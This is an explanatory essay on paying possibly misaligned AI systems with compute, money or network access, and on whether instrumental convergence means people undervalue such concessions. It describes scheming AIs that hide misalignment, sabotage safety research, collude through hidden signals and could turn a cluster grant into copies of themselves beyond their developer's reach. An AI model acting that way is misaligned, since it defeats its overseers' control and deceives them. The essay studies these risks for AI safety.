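# Why humans may undervalue compute, money and network access as concessions to AI

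## Compute, money and network access as payments to AI systems

Several AI safety researchers have proposed that developers pay AI systems to cooperate, including misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The usual offers are money and compute, the processor time on which AI models run. Network access, the permission to exchange data with machines beyond an AI's own, is similar because all three help with many different goals. A concession is a resource or permission that people grant an AI system as their side of a deal. Whether people would misjudge how much these concessions are worth to the AI that receives them is an open question.

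In 2025, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the example of a developer that offers its AI control over $1 billion of spending in return for convincing evidence of the AI's own misalignment. The AI may direct the spending as it likes, provided the developer can make sure that this does not raise the risk of AIs seizing power from humans. The developer knows what the offer costs, but its value to the AI depends on what the AI wants and what it could do with the money. A developer that has only just learned of the misalignment knows little about either.

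Finnveden's other proposed offers range from small, immediate ones (flexible compute, or a promise not to run copies of the AI on certain inputs) to a company pledging 10% of its equity to future payments. He roughly estimated that this pledge would reduce the risk of AI takeover by about 0.1 percentage points, but warned against taking the calculation at face value.

### Why anyone would pay an AI

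Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for such payments. A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment and works strategically against its developers. An early schemer is too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its aims.

Under the proposed deal, the AI shows how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports security holes it has found, and reveals any signals its copies use to collude. In return, the developer donates to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI and the trustees could spend the money on computing power for the AI to reflect on its values, give it to a cause the AI favours, or invest it and later run copies of the AI. Most of the money would stay in escrow until there are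 better tools for checking whether the AI kept its word.

An early schemer might accept payment because its alternatives are poor. A more capable model will soon replace it, so it would benefit from a later takeover only if the successor that took over cared about its goals. The successor might share those goals by luck, but Redwood Research considers this unlikely if training could produce a wide range of goals. The successor might also reward the early schemer for helping, but the two cannot agree on terms beforehand, whereas humans already exist and can negotiate. Or the early schemer could secretly shape the successor's training, but it would have to instil its chosen goals covertly, when its own developers failed to do so openly.

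*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* puts the choice into an inequality. The AI cooperates if

$$U(C)\,p(H) > [U(T) - U(C)]\,p(D)$$

Here $U(C)$ is the value the AI places on the compensation, $U(T)$ the value it places on an AI takeover, $p(H)$ the probability that humans win, and $p(D)$ the probability that this one AI's defection makes them lose. Set $U(T)$ at 100. If $p(H)$ is 0.9 and $p(D)$ is 0.01, compensation worth more than about 1.1 is enough. If both probabilities are 0.5, it has to be worth more than 50. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the same threshold of one half for an AI that values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. With an even chance of successful takeover, such an AI would want more than half the universe. The proposals concentrate on weak AIs because stronger ones would require much more compensation.

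The inequality assumes that the AI believes the offer. Finnveden supposed that humans sincerely offer half of all future resources and have a 50% chance of following through, and that the AI discounts the offer by half again because it cannot trust its evidence. The offer is then worth an eighth of future resources to the AI. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) treats the AI's inability to trust its evidence as a key bottleneck, since a developer controls its AI's training data and tool outputs and could fabricate the foundation's website or the signed contract.

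AIs may also not want payment in any ordinary sense. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AIs need only act as though they can make deals (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*). On that view, an AI "wants" whatever would change its behaviour if offered. Transformer describes one test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with an offer to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection directly to Fish. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a project page, likewise reports no improvement from offering current AIs incentives to find misalignment. Neither result is much evidence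 about a future schemer with long-term plans, but together they give no support to the idea that today's models place a high value on money.

### Why general-purpose resources, and who controls them

A developer that suspects its AI of hiding its goals cannot simply offer it whatever it values for its own sake. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests instead offering goods that AIs with many different values would want, such as freedom and resources. He adds that anyone who fears an AI will go rogue to get such goods already accepts that they motivate it to some degree.

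An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an AI that wants to maximise paperclips has a derived demand for zinc. Zinc is of little use to an AI that wants to prove theorems. Compute would help both, so a developer that doesn't know which AI it is dealing with can offer compute and expect interest. But the developer can't tell how much the compute is worth to the AI, because that depends on the AI's goal, which the developer doesn't know.

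Today, paying an AI means that a person or organisation holds money and agrees to spend it on the AI's behalf. AIs are not legal persons and cannot directly enforce a contract, so Redwood Research wants a foundation with trustees. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and give AIs the rights to own property and make contracts, as corporations have. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses such a legal vehicle, the "A-corp", and addresses the worry that it would give a deceptive AI resources it could not easily have gathered otherwise. It replies that misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, by less visible means, and that courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets. Confiscation works for assets still within a court's reach, but cryptocurrency offers a route with fewer gatekeepers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025)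 warns that such access could cause new kinds of harm, partly because money makes nearly every final goal easier to reach.

Paying an AI in compute would mean giving it time on processors in a data centre, with some freedom over what to run. Carlsmith's version is "limited control over a safe compute cluster", and *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* also keeps the compute inside a secure environment. Data centre owners and those who rent from them control compute, and a developer may only be renting. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic-SpaceX compute deal shows how tokens are taking over the economy*, describes Anthropic buying computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk wrote that his company reserves the right to withdraw if Anthropic's AI engages in activity harmful to humanity. A developer that rents on such terms can promise its AI a cluster only for as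 long as the owner agrees.

Unlike compute and money, network access is something writers on deals with AI seldom list as a payment. Whoever runs an AI decides which outside machines, accounts and tools it can reach, and safety researchers mostly discuss how to narrow that reach. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* includes revoking internet access among the sanctions a government could impose on an AI that steals. Carlsmith lists communication channels among the things a developer might limit for safety, but his possible rewards include a limited ability to act on the real world, with heavy vetting of each request. He acknowledges that such rewards can conflict with the effort to close off an AI's dangerous options.

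The three also differ in how far the giver can take them back. A developer can switch off a cluster or close a connection, but it can't recall money already spent or data already sent.

### What it would mean to undervalue a concession

Suppose that a company offers an AI a month on an isolated computing cluster in return for a report on the security holes the AI has found. The report is worth $5 million to the company (the figures in this example are invented). Four other quantities matter and are easy to confuse with one another.

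| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the cluster to the company | $1 million |
| Worth of the cluster to the AI | $20 million |
| The company's estimate of that worth | $2 million |
| Later harm to the company from the AI's use of the cluster | nothing, or $30 million |

"Worth to the AI" here means the smallest sum of money the AI would accept instead of the cluster. This measure is imperfect because money is one of the resources in dispute, but it puts everything in one unit. The valuation gap is the difference, or the ratio, between what a concession is worth to the AI and what the human negotiator believes it is worth to the AI. In this case, the gap is $18 million, or a factor of ten.

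If the trade causes no later harm, the company gains $4 million, because it gives up $1 million and receives a report worth $5 million. The AI values the cluster at twenty times its cost, but this does not hurt the company, since trade happens because buyers value goods above what sellers give up for them. At most, the company has bargained badly. If it had known how much the AI valued the cluster, it might have asked for much more than one report, provided the AI had more to give.

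If the AI's month on the cluster also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage costing the company $30 billion, the expected loss is $30 million. The real cost of the concession is then $31 million, but the company has sold it for $5 million.

In negotiation theory, a party's best alternative to a deal is what it can get by walking away, and its reservation price is the worst terms it would accept. Redwood Research says the human side's reservation price depends mainly on whether it could deal with other AIs instead and on how much this AI can help. In the example, the company thought it should accept any report worth more than $1 million, but its true reservation price was a report worth $31 million. Undervaluing a concession is therefore a mistake only if the giver would have asked for more or refused had it known the concession's true worth or later harm.

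The gap between how much an AI values a resource and how much humans value it need not match the harm that granting it could do. Transformer mentions anecdotal evidence that Claude, given tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to spend freely, uses them to make pictures of fractals. An AI could value a compute cluster enormously for that purpose and hurt no one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends granting AIs most of what they want when developers give up little by doing so, but excludes goods that are easy to provide and instrumental to long-term power. For example, a developer can easily give an AI a high score in training, but if the AI wants the score because it leads to lasting influence, the developer can't judge the danger by how easy the score is to give.

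General-purpose resources are a difficult case because the same fact can determine both how much they are worth to an AI and how much granting them harms humans. If compute is worth $20 million to an AI because of what the AI could do with it, some of those uses may be harmful. One possible harm is that humans have a weaker position in the next negotiation. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), exchange can leave humans better off than their baseline only while the AI remains sufficiently dependent on them. A concession that made the AI more independent could therefore make later deals unfavorable to the people who granted it.

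The company also cannot count on the AI to correct its estimate. Redwood Research draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational parties go to war. In Fearon's account, each side has private information about its capabilities and attitude to risk, and can gain by misrepresenting it. An AI that values the cluster at $20 million would gain by bargaining as though it were worth $2 million.

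People disagree about whether real concessions resemble the $30 million case. One argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the claim that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would by default have incentives to acquire computing power and other resources. It seems to follow that a capable planner (an agent that works out which sequence of actions best serves its goal) would value such concessions far more than people expect. Critics reply that the thesis shows at most that resources are often useful. To establish a large gap between an AI's valuation and people's expectations, they argue, one would need to know more about how useful the resources are to a particular AI in a particular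 situation. Others accept that a gap may exist but consider it manageable, because compute and money have market prices that guide the giver, and developers can keep payments small and vet how AIs spend them.

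## The argument that capable planners value general-purpose resources far more than people expect

The argument for a large valuation gap combines instrumental convergence with the idea that a better planner can do more with the same grant. People who judge a grant by the uses they can think of would therefore underestimate its worth to the AI. Researchers have argued for instrumental convergence since 2008 and have proved versions of it in simple models, but the works described below do not compare an AI's valuation with a human negotiator's. The full argument has six steps, some much better supported than others.

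| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| General-purpose resources help with most goals | Plausible in general, proved in simple models |
| A resource is worth the best plan with it minus the best plan without it | A definition |
| The AI knows better uses for the resource than the negotiator does | Plausible if the AI plans better than people do |
| The AI does not have equally good ways of managing without the resource | Assumed |
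| The negotiator counts only the uses he can imagine | Assumed |
| Conversion, reinvestment and irreversibility widen the gap | Plausible, but of unknown size |

### Why resources serve almost any goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) called an AI's incentives to acquire resources and use them efficiently "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the example of a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to acquire both, although neither is part of its goal. It would also rather have them sooner, to use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

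The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the convergence thesis, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue means that are useful for a wide range of goals. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a recent book on AI risk, compares such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a craving. Most people file a tax return to save themselves trouble, not because they crave filing one, and an AI could want compute in the same unemotional way.

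Bostrom argued that an AI could have reason to want more resources than it needs to run its own mind, even if it had no society to impress. People accumulate wealth largely for status and influence, but the value of resources depends on their possible uses, which depend on the available technology. An AI could use more compute to run faster and for longer, and more physical resources to build backup systems and defences. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from outside to protect that region and to calculate how best to arrange it.

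One of Bostrom's own examples shows that an AI can keep wanting more of a resource without valuing it highly. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check its count repeatedly. If there is a 10% chance that it has miscounted, and each check catches nine errors in ten, the first check raises its chance of success from 90% to 99%, the second to 99.9% and the third to 99.99%. More compute would always help this AI a little, but after a few checks it would have almost no reason to give anything up to get it.

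At the other extreme, Bostrom considered an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. Such an agent would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence, and on compute if it needs compute to do that. Both agents fit the convergence thesis, so a developer can't tell from the thesis alone whether its AI would give up almost nothing for a cluster or almost anything.

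### What the formal models prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes convergence mathematically. In its model, an agent takes actions that move it between states of the world. The agent's goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows the best possible plan for its goal. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight it gives later rewards, with values near 1 for a patient agent.

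They define the POWER of a state $s$ as the average value that an optimal agent could achieve from there, over a distribution of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it starts in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

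In a small example decision graph, an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads only to outcome A, while the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose between B, C and D. All four outcomes are permanent, and the agent cares only about which one it ends in. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might give each outcome a random value, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under one such goal, A is worth 0.9, B 0.2, C 0.5 and D 0.6, so the agent can achieve 0.9 on the left but only 0.6 on the right.

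Averaged over all goals, the left path is worth 1/2, because the agent gets whatever A is worth. The right path is worth 3/4, because the agent can pick the highest of three random numbers. These averages are the POWER of the two positions. In general, a position with $n$ such outcomes has POWER $n/(n+1)$. The agent goes right whenever the best of the four outcomes is B, C or D, which happens for three quarters of goals.

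Turner and colleagues prove a more general tendency without assuming that every value is equally likely. In a choice where left leads only to outcome A and right leads to a choice of B, C or D, any goal that makes A the best outcome can be turned into one that favours the right by swapping the values of A and B. Each goal that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many rearrangements of a goal's values favour the right as the left. With four different values, 18 of the 24 rearrangements favour the right. The proof works whenever one branch contains a copy of everything the other branch offers.

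The theorem is about positions in a graph. Treating money or compute as a junction is an interpretation, though a natural one, since each opens up many outcomes. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to gain power by accumulating resources at the expense of other agents. They also caution that trained AI systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world.

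The theorem also covers only how many goals favour a branch, not how much each goal gains from it. In the example, the junction is worth 1.5 times as much as the single outcome. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, adding more outcomes can't raise that ratio above 2. The ratio can be much larger if good outcomes are rare. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, three outcomes are worth almost three times as much as one, and a thousand are worth about 630 times as much. A flexible resource is therefore worth far more than a single outcome only if it opens up a great many outcomes and few of them would satisfy the agent.

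An agent won't necessarily choose the position with more POWER, either. In another of the paper's graphs, one path leads to a junction with three outcomes, and a different path leads to a junction with only two of those three. The three-outcome junction has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour for most goals, so the path to the two-outcome junction is optimal for two thirds of goals. An AI that already has a direct route to its goal could likewise prefer something specific to a flexible resource.

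In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers a broader class of decision problems and lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. However, an observer can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. A developer deciding whether to offer an AI money or compute may therefore be unable to tell which would make it more powerful.

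Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources explicitly. They divide the world into regions, and what the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. The agent picks the plan that leads to the final state it likes best. Since it can always leave a resource unused, having more never hurts it. A resource has positive value whenever the best plan the agent could hope to follow requires it.

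The main theorem concerns a region whose condition the agent doesn't care about. Suppose that resources from this region would allow a better plan than any the agent could carry out without them, and that extracting them causes the agent no lasting loss. Then every optimal plan interferes with the region to get them. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

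They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, where the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit. An agent that cares about ten bits, all set to 0, and has no other source of energy can burn five of them to flip the other five, ending with five 1s. If it can also burn ten bits in a region it doesn't care about, it can flip all ten of its own. The outside energy therefore gains the agent five extra 1s, though an eleventh unit would add nothing.

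Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is close to omniscient, so the theorems may have little bearing on which plans a limited AI would find. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects instead that a resource's usefulness for a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue that resource at the expense of its other goals.

### From useful to undervalued

To compare an AI's valuation with a negotiator's, one needs to say what a resource is worth to a particular agent. The toy universe already suggests how:

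$$\text{worth of a resource} = V(\text{best plan with it}) - V(\text{best plan without it})$$

$V$ is how much the agent values a plan, and "best" means the best plan the agent knows and can carry out. Decision theorists treat information in the same way. Bostrom notes that in formal models, the value of information is the expected result of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it, so information that will never change a decision has no value.

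In the earlier example, a company offers its AI a month on an isolated cluster. The AI values this at $20 million, but the company guesses $2 million. Suppose the AI's best plan is worth $5 million to it without the cluster and $25 million with it. The company is right about the $5 million, but it has thought of only a few ways to use the cluster, and the best of these would be worth $7 million to the AI. It subtracts $5 million from $7 million and gets $2 million.

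The company's error comes entirely from the plans missing from its list. If the AI could carry out every plan on the list, and the company has valued each one correctly, then the AI's actual best plan is at least as good as the best one listed. The company has treated the value of the best listed plan as an estimate of what the AI could achieve with the cluster, when it is only a lower bound.

An appendix by Turner and colleagues shows how the value of a position rises with an agent's knowledge. They redefine POWER so that it depends on the best plan the agent knows about, rather than the best plan that exists. In their example, an agent chooses between left and right. If it goes left, it can reach either of two outcomes. If it goes right, it has an astronomically large number of possible actions. Two of these each lead to a different special outcome, and the rest all lead to the same ordinary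 one.

Consider three agents that are in the same situation and differ only in what they know. If each outcome again has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. An agent that knows everything except the two special actions can choose among three outcomes, and averages 3/4. One that knows all the actions can choose among five, and averages 5/6.

The same example shows that a negotiator could get the order of two concessions wrong. The left side is worth 2/3 with or without knowledge of the special actions, but that knowledge raises the value of the right side from 1/2 to 3/4. A negotiator who didn't know about the special actions would think it safer to concede the right side, and would give away the more valuable one.

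People may recognize that their list of uses is incomplete even if they can't complete it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a weak player facing a very strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. A company could similarly predict that a capable AI would make good use of a cluster without knowing how, and add a margin to its estimate of the cluster's value to the AI. The argument so far doesn't rule this out, so the claim that negotiators count only the uses they can imagine is an assumption about people that needs its own evidence.

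Some uses of a resource are easy to miss because they depend on chance. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. They regard the money as a source of power because it makes the traveller's plan robust. Suppose, with invented figures, that the taxi costs $40, missing the flight costs $600, and the bus breaks down one time in ten. The traveller keeps her $40 nine times in ten and spends it to avoid losing $600 the other time, so having it leaves her $96 better off on average than having nothing. An observer who looked only at her planned spending would conclude that she had no use for the money.

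The argument is weakest on what the AI could do without the resource, because a better planner may also know better ways of managing without it. If the AI in the cluster example already had a plan worth $24 million that needed no cluster, the cluster would be worth only $1 million to it, and the company's guess of $2 million would be too high. The lower bound therefore applies to what the AI could do with the cluster. It applies to the cluster's worth only if the company has not underestimated what the AI could do without it.

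The gap can therefore be large only if planning skill adds more to the value of having a resource than to the value of going without it. Economists call such a skill and resource complements. Levinstein and Rushing give the example of a car, which is much more useful for getting to work on time if one can drive. But skill can also replace a resource. For example, an efficient algorithm can finish a task on a small machine when a poor one would need a large machine.

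Complementarity is most plausible for an AI that has many good plans and almost no resources to carry them out. A misaligned AI confined to its developer's servers might be in that position. In an extreme hypothetical case, Omohundro suggests that a very poor AI system might accept payment to change its goals so that they promote a marketer's products, even though he expects AI systems to guard their goals more carefully than anything else. This follows from the subtraction, because an agent whose best plan without resources is nearly worthless will give up a great deal to get some.

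A negotiator can also imagine uses that the AI has no interest in. Levinstein and Rushing observe that money helps with many goals but isn't especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. A developer that doesn't know its AI's goal can at best average over the goals it considers likely, as POWER does. That average may be far too low or far too high for a particular AI.

### Conversion, reinvestment and irreversibility

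Money buys compute, compute can produce work that sells for money, and network access lets an AI exchange one for the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares account for such exchanges by treating technology as a resource that lets its holder turn some resources into others. In Omohundro's account, a rational system would move resources between uses until an extra unit contributed equally to its goal in every use. If an AI can convert resources freely, a grant of compute is worth as much to it as the best use of that grant in any form, minus whatever is lost in conversion. A company that thinks of the grant only as processor time will overlook its value in other forms.

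Conversion also makes the value of one concession depend on which others the AI has. Money is of little use to an AI without a network connection through which to spend it, and having money makes a connection more useful. Together, they may be worth much more than the sum of what each is worth alone. A developer that grants money in one deal and network access in a later one could value each correctly on its own and still ask too little in return for the pair. The size of this effect varies by case, and conversion can also narrow the gap between what a resource is worth to an AI and what people expect. If an AI has money and can rent compute on the open market, an extra cluster is worth little more to it than the rent it saves.

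Resources can also produce more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that needs some resources at the start but causes no permanent loss of them. Building solar panels uses energy, for example, but the panels eventually collect more than was used. Omohundro makes a similar point about efficiency, that a system spends resources once to discover a better algorithm and benefits from it for the rest of its lifetime. Bostrom gives the example of a space probe that builds copies of itself, where the resources used to launch one successful probe could eventually yield a large part of the observable universe.

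People know about investment too, so reinvestment widens the gap only if the AI can earn a higher return than the negotiator assumes. A modest difference is enough if the AI has time. If the company thinks its AI can increase a grant by 5% a month and the AI can manage 10%, then after two years the AI has about three times as much as the company expected. Whether an AI could sustain such returns is an empirical question. Bostrom himself allows that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may often find it not worth investing in more, and that late starters may find that competitors have already taken what was available.

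An irreversible grant is worth more to the AI because the AI can build longer plans on it, but it also takes away the giver's chance to correct a mistake. Turner and colleagues prove that reversible moves change a patient agent's POWER very little. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. In the graph above, moving irreversibly from a junction with three outcomes to a single outcome lowers POWER by 0.25. By analogy, a company that can withdraw a grant at will loses little by making it, while a company that can't may lose a lot. This is only an analogy because the theorem covers a single agent with no other party to bargain with.

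A grant can also become harder to reverse after the AI has received it. Omohundro expects AI systems to store their data redundantly and keep copies of themselves in different places, since damage is usually local. If its cluster has a network connection, an AI could use some of its time there to make money or to store data and copies of itself elsewhere, and the company couldn't recover any of these by switching off the cluster. Before making the grant, the company has to consider the least recoverable form the AI could convert it into.

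## The argument that instrumental convergence is too weak to support a large gap

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence is strong enough to support predictions about what AIs will do. Most of them are arguing against the claim that a superintelligent AI would by default disempower humanity, so their objections have to be adapted before they apply to how much an AI would give for a month's use of a computing cluster.

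### A useful means is not always one an agent pursues

In stating the convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that because certain means would help with a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do, as well as on how useful the means would be.

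*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, adds that agents usually have several goals. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe require that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that the leading formal results face five challenges, and the later paper concludes that those results do not establish the stronger claim.

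A resource can be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing. A deal makes that difference much smaller, because the developer hands over the money and the AI doesn't have to rob a bank or spend years getting rich. The AI mainly has to provide whatever the developer asks for in return. How much it would offer depends on how useful the resource is to have, and Gallow finds it plausible that at least some of the means on Bostrom's list would be useful to most agents.

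However, it takes very little for a resource to count as useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, then more power is always worth having, but Gallow points out that the same is true of birthday candles with no downside. Even extra options can be a burden, since a longer menu takes longer to choose from. Showing that an AI has some use for a compute cluster therefore doesn't show whether the cluster is worth $20 to it or $20 million. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks that even if almost every agent has some reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, the reason is usually very weak.

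The scruples Thorstad describes also limit what an AI would give in exchange for resources. An AI that wants compute but also cares about honesty might trade a true report on security holes for a computing cluster, but refuse to write a false one however much compute it was offered.

A further objection is that some AIs may not search for ways to use extra resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes "pseudo-agents", which push towards an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. One could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, without ever looking for a new way to tidy. Giving this system a compute cluster would achieve nothing. The valuation gap comes from plans that the AI knows and the negotiator doesn't, so a system that never searches for plans would not create a gap.

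Grace guessed in 2022 that the AI systems of the time were closer to this reflexive kind, and suggested that buyers might keep preferring predictable systems. But the proposed payments are mostly meant for schemers, which already plan, and a developer has little reason to bargain with an AI that can't.

### Different goals may call for different means

Gallow also tests the convergence thesis directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires nobody knows anything. A "world" is one complete way that things might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world $W$ a number $D(W)$, which is higher the more she would like it. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

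$$EU(A)=\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

Here $P_A(W)$ is the probability she gives to world $W$ on the supposition that she performs act $A$.

Bostrom holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so Gallow treats Sia's desires as if they were chosen at random. He assumes that every world has the same expected value for her, and that a world's actual value is as likely to be above that expected value by a given amount as below it. He also assumes that how much she likes some worlds is no guide to how much she likes the rest.

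Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. So in a one-off decision, no act can have more than a 50% chance of being her favourite, because she would have to prefer it to every alternative. If Sia can also care about which act she performs, each act has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three options, and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four.

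Random desires still produce some biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow derives it by adding the assumption that the values of worlds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the same one for every world. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The spread of an act's expected utility is 1 if its outcome is certain and 1/2 if it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. A wider spread makes an act both more likely to come out best and more likely to come out worst. If Sia has one act of the first kind and two of the second, she chooses the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. The effect is similarly mild in Gallow's own example, where the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.

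He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Sia may leave more to chance by improving her own intelligence, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. If so, the bias towards leaving less to chance could lead an AI to prefer a specific, guaranteed favour to a flexible grant of compute.

In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. If she keeps them, she can later choose between two prizes, but if she changes them, her new desires will settle which prize she takes. She is therefore comparing the better of two worlds with a single third one, and if all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this bias, denying that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Neither position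 has much bearing on money or compute.

The most important bias here is towards choices that leave more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it and end the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten. This bias is much stronger than the bias against leaving things to chance, and it rests on the same kind of counting as Turner and colleagues' theorem about POWER.

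Leaving more choices open is different from gathering resources or staying safe. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random and all else is equal, she is more likely to play than not, because playing can lead to further choices. She may therefore prefer an option that opens up many decisions to one that makes her secure.

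The prize game also suggests a reply to Gallow. Even if all complete plans are equally likely to suit Sia, nearly all of them can begin the same way, as nine of the ten plans in the game begin by waiting. If most of the plans open to an AI began with getting money or compute, random desires would strongly favour that first step. Whether real plans are like this depends on the AI's situation. In an online exchange about a draft of his paper, Gallow told a reader that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. He thought objections should focus on how he spread probabilities over desires.

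There is a good case against Gallow's use of random draws to model an AI's desires. An agent that wants paperclips likes a world with 1,001 paperclips about as much as a world with 1,000. A random draw will almost never produce such an agent, because it fixes the value of each world separately. A typical draw produces an agent with unrelated preferences about every detail of the world, including its own actions. Resources have no general use to that agent because it has no general goal. An AI trained on tasks seems more likely to want something that comes in amounts, such as proofs or profits. Gallow calls it a fair concern that training an AI for a task would make it more likely to want to perform that task, but he sets the concern aside to examine Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

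The claim about valuation can also hold if Gallow is right about random desires, because a company bargains with one particular AI. If that AI wants to prove theorems, it may value a computing cluster highly, regardless of how most possible minds would value it. But this depends on the particular AI's goals, and the argument from convergence was supposed to work without the company having to know them.

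### Goals that are easily satisfied or soon over

Some goals need few resources. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. Grace likewise allows that even an agent that always maximises its utility might have little interest in controlling everything if it were easy to satisfy or cared only about the near future.

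Sharadin turns this into an objection by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. On his account, doing $X$ rather than $Y$ promotes a goal if success is more likely given $X$ than given $Y$. It would be natural to compare every action with doing nothing instead, but that fails when, for example, a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

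Whether an agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources depends on the alternative. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent would act on this reason only if those were its main options. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be more worrying, but for many goals the extra resources don't help. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and $1 million would hinder someone whose goal is to be middle class.

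The value of a concession also depends on what the AI could do without it. These comparisons show that a second million dollars may be worth nothing to an AI that already has one million, but the first dollar could still be worth a lot to an AI that has nothing. Sharadin's own example, which compares having extreme resources with having none, supports the view that the first grant would be highly valuable.

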